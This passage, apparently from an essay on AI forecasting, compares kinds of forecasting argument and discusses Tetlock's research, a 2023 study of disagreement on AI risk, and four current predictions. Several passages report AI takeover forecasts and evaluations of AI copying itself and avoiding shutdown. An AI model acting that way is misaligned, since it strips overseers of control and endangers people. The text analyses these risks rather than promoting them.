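| Extending a measured trend | Moravec's 1998 forecast that cheap machines would have his estimate of the brain's computing power in the 2020s | Kurzweil's forecast of computing power in 2019, about 1,800 times too high | The forecast is about the quantity measured, and the causes of the trend last |
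| Extrapolating from a demonstration | Branwen's argument from GPT-3 that larger networks would gain new abilities | Eighteen promises about driverless cars, all missed | The remaining work is more of the same |
| Arguing from how a task feels to people | Bar-Hillel's observation that translators rely on knowing the sizes of things | The 1966 plan for machine vision, more than forty years late | The forecaster asks what a task requires, not how hard it is |
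| Arguing that something is impossible in principle | Edmonds's proof that no intelligence is best at everything, which rules out very little | Dreyfus's claim that digital computers could not do non-formal tasks | A theory as secure as physics limits what the machine can do |
| Diagnosing a flaw in a method | Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules | Lighthill's claim that the combinatorial explosion ruled out useful learning | The claim stays limited to that method |
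| Reasoning from past cycles of hype | The 1984 warning of an AI winter | Caplan's forecast of exam grades, about six years too slow | The claim is about investment, sales or adoption |

Most of the good dates came from measured trends. Besides Moravec's, they include Coles's correct year for the decisive chess match and Yamashita's 2011 estimate for Go, which was at most about a year early. But a trend is a poor guide to anything other than the quantity being measured. Moravec was right about processors but wrong about the household robots he expected them to make possible. The programmer Dan Luu's 2022 review of futurists includes an example from outside AI. In 1998 Patrick Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. The price did fall, but people bought mobile phones instead of extra lines.

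A demonstration proves that something is possible, but how long the rest takes depends on the kind of work left. Driverless cars still needed years of new work, while language models mostly needed larger networks and more training, which companies could buy. AI for mathematics turned out to be more like language models than driverless cars. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false, but AI solved one within nine months after the deadline.

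The best skeptical forecasts came from diagnosing a flaw in a method. Dreyfus, Bar-Hillel and Marcus each explained why the programs of their day would fall short, and were largely right about those programs. But each then ruled out approaches that later worked. A person can know what is wrong with one method without knowing how soon somebody will find another.

Past hype is a poor basis for predicting what a machine can do. By 2022 Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the safe side against someone with an extreme opinion. He then bet against ChatGPT's successors on an economics exam, reasoning that most new technologies are oversold, but a product can be oversold and still pass the exam. Brooks had more success with self-driving cars, where he was forecasting when companies would run large services.

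### Few cases, chosen afterwards

There are few independent cases to compare, because a single development, larger neural networks with more training, determined the outcome of nearly all the forecasts about benchmarks, exams, image generators and Olympiad problems. Even if a kind of argument had succeeded in three out of four independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 20% to 99%.

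Comparing kinds of argument by their best successes, chosen in hindsight, favors the kinds people have tried most often. People have extended trends in AI far more often than they have tried to prove something impossible, and the best of many attempts will look impressive even if the method is poor. Some successes also fit more than one kind of argument. Branwen relied on both a measured curve and a demonstration, so someone who wanted to make extending trends look better could count that success as an example of it.

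Trend extrapolation also works only while the trend lasts. Extrapolating the growth in processor clock speeds gave accurate forecasts until about 2005. Luu found that Alvin Toffler, who wrote the 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, often picked out trends just before they stopped. The forecast also depends on which period is extrapolated. For METR's time horizons, the faster pace of 2025 gave a forecast for December 2026 more than twice as high as the older trend did.

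Some of the differences can be supported without counting cases. A prediction that computers will never do something is logically weak because a single success at any time would refute it. Predicting what computers will do from a forecast of computing power always requires a further assumption.

### One big idea or many

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He called experts who explain most things by one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combine many ideas and change their minds readily "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialties. Fame and credentials did not make experts more accurate. Simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than either group.

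Tetlock doubts that anyone can forecast politics or the economy ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes him as writing that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". It also cites a 2023 study in which experts' forecasts for 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. But those forecasts were about slow-moving features of world politics, so people who expected no change would probably have scored well too.

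Luu found something similar among futurists. None of those who made enough specific predictions to score got more than about 10% right. Those who applied one idea to everything generally did badly, "whether or not their favored big ideas were correct". The more accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, got about half of his 2004 predictions right. But Luu chose the accurate forecasters from memory, so this contrast is weaker evidence than the futurists' low scores.

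AI fits this pattern only in part. Kurzweil and Zitron are good examples of hedgehogs. But the most successful idea of the past decade, that networks would keep improving as they grew, was one big idea. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who tend to think like foxes, underestimated its effects more than the experts did.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute poor expert forecasts mainly to the task. Experts do well on repeated problems that they can break into parts and get quick feedback on. Someone predicting a date for human-level AI has almost none of these advantages. Armstrong's team therefore recommends asking experts to design a simple model and then using the model instead of their judgement.

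The evidence from AI partly supports this. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended current trends beat the typical participant. Forecasts made without a model can also vary a lot. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart. But a careful model can be wrong too, and AI Futures Project's model was apparently wrong about how soon AI would speed up AI research.

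A forecasting model is most useful when progress comes from what Armstrong and colleagues call "grind", work and money that reliably bring a goal closer. They contrast this with insight, which needs an unexpected idea. In 2014 they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where it would be very hard to predict when a solution would come, and Alpöge and Claude proved it twelve years later. If companies can now get new ideas by running AI models on thousands of problems, some discoveries may become as predictable as progress from grind, but forecasters have not yet shown that they can predict them.

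### Looking for questions that would change minds

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find questions whose answers, mostly available by 2030, would change their minds. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes a concerned group of eleven experts and a skeptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

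The concerned group and the skeptics forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned forecasters who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after GPT-4, so debate doesn't fully explain even that group's change. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap either, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

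One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They expected questions about economic effects and most questions about AI's abilities to narrow it less, although skeptics and enthusiasts often argue about them.

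One of the institute's numerical examples helps explain why such questions change estimates so little. A concerned person starts with an estimate of 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as it must be for anyone who is consistent. The reassuring answer would change the estimate a lot but is unlikely, and the likely answer would add less than five points.

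The groups agreed on more than these estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mainly about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Even so, one skeptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

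### How far a record should move a reader

Suppose a reader starts out trusting two groups equally, one that expects fast progress in AI and one that expects slow progress. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters and gave the Olympiad medal 3.7 times the probability. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI results gives about 65. But the results weren't independent, so it is safer to treat them as a single question and use their typical ratio, about 3. By Bayes' rule, odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and the reader's trust in the group that expects fast progress rises from 50% to 75%.

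On the next benchmark question, the faster group gives a high score a 60% chance and the slower group gives it 20%. Before seeing the record, the reader would have weighted the groups equally and said 40%. The reader now gives the faster group a weight of 0.75 and says 50% (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20).

Now suppose the two groups give the same chances of catastrophe as the participants in the 2023 experiment, 20% and 0.12%. If the reader trusts them equally, the reader's estimate is 10.1%. If the new trust carried over in full, the estimate would rise to 15.0%. But a catastrophe also depends on whether capable machines would seek power and whether people could stop them, and benchmark scores don't measure either. Suppose the reader sees only a one-in-five chance that whatever made one group better at predicting benchmarks also makes it better at predicting catastrophe. In the other four cases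 out of five, the record is irrelevant and trust in each group stays at 50%.

| Question | Trust in the faster group | Estimate before seeing the record | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 75% | 40% | 50% |
| Catastrophe, if the record carries over fully | 75% | 10.1% | 15.0% |
| Catastrophe, if there is a one-in-five chance that it carries over | 55% | 10.1% | 11.1% |

The same record therefore shifts the reader's estimate by ten points on the benchmark and one point on catastrophe. The one-in-five figure is an assumption, but a low figure is reasonable because forecasters' accuracy in the tournament had no significant correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

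Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about whose forecasts were right. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* compares a forecaster who gives a disaster a 2% chance with one who gives it about 0%. If the true chance is 2% a year, thirty years will still pass without a disaster 55% of the time (0.98³⁰), and in that case the second forecaster will have the better record throughout.

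### Four current claims

| Claim | Main argument | What would count against it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, August 2026: AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level | Trend in computing power | One digital task that people still do better | End of 2027 |
| Yann LeCun, November 2026: training on text alone will never produce human-level AI | Flaw in a method | A human-level system trained only on text | No date |
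| Expert panel, spring 2026: AI will beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in about 2050, if it does so before 2100 | Pooled judgement | AI that does this within a few years | No firm date |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026: high risk of an AI takeover within three years | Recent acceleration | Three years of rapid development without a takeover | November 2029 |

Musk's claim is the easiest to refute. It covers coding, research, writing, legal work and design, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'*, so failure at any one of them would refute it. His August post gave no reason for the claim. When he made a similar one in 2024, in a passage Marcus quotes, he argued that the computing power dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every nine months. Even if that was true, the figure measures how much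 hardware companies install, not what AI can do with it.

The bet between Marcus and Brundage also tests Musk's claim, because it has the same deadline and they deliberately left out physical tasks. Musk is wrong if AI still fails even one of the ten tasks, so his claim will almost certainly turn out to be false.

LeCun argues that a method is flawed, which is the kind of argument skeptics have done best with, but his "never" makes the claim impossible to confirm. His numbers have also changed. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, he puts a child's visual input at 2 million bytes a second, a tenth of his earlier figure, or about 115 trillion bytes over 16,000 waking hours. He puts a model's training text at 20–30 trillion pieces of about three bytes each, or 60–90 trillion bytes. The fifty-fold difference he used to cite has almost disappeared, but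 his conclusion hasn't changed, so it can't depend on this calculation.

LeCun's claim about text is unlikely to get a fair test because the leading models also train on images. His broader claim, that language models are a dead end, is easier to check. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he holds this view and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company. These models are meant to predict what happens in the physical world. According to IT之家, he pointed out in Seoul in October that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. If a system built around a language model learns to drive that quickly, he will be wrong about the dead end. So far, skeptics' doubts have held up longest on physical work.

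The panel's date is a pooled judgement, and other methods give earlier ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. It also suggests two developments that should lead people who expect AGI later to reconsider: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Cotra's latest guess is that by the end of 2026, AI will complete tasks of more than 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, with 50% reliability. The panel has also underestimated progress on several shorter-term questions. Cotra's guess and the panel's underestimates are both reasons to expect the milestone before 2050, though neither gives a specific date.

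Christiano's warning is the most serious of the four. He warns of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He called the chance of this within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down.

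Christiano also said that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Wells's subtitle turns this into "AI will probably kill most of us", which doesn't follow, because the most likely cause of death can still be less likely than all the others combined. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States, but it accounts for only about a fifth of deaths.

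Part of his evidence, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), is that the past three to six months look like what he would expect shortly before a disaster. This supports his warning only if such months are less likely when no disaster follows. Rapid progress and rule-breaking by AI systems could also come before companies fix the problem. He gave Olympiad gold only an 8% chance, so his record doesn't suggest a habit of exaggeration, but it offers little evidence about takeovers.

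If the three years pass without a takeover, that will be weak evidence against Christiano's 50% estimate. His credibility relative to someone who gives a 1% chance would fall by a factor of only about two (0.99/0.5). If governments slow development, perhaps because of warnings like his, the estimate won't be tested.

Christiano's forecast about superintelligence is a better one to watch. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, that would favour him by a factor of 33 over someone who gave it a 1% chance. If it has not arrived and companies have not slowed down, that would favour the doubter by a factor of 1.5. By then, METR or a similar organisation may also have answered the 2023 participants' question about self-copying and shutdown.
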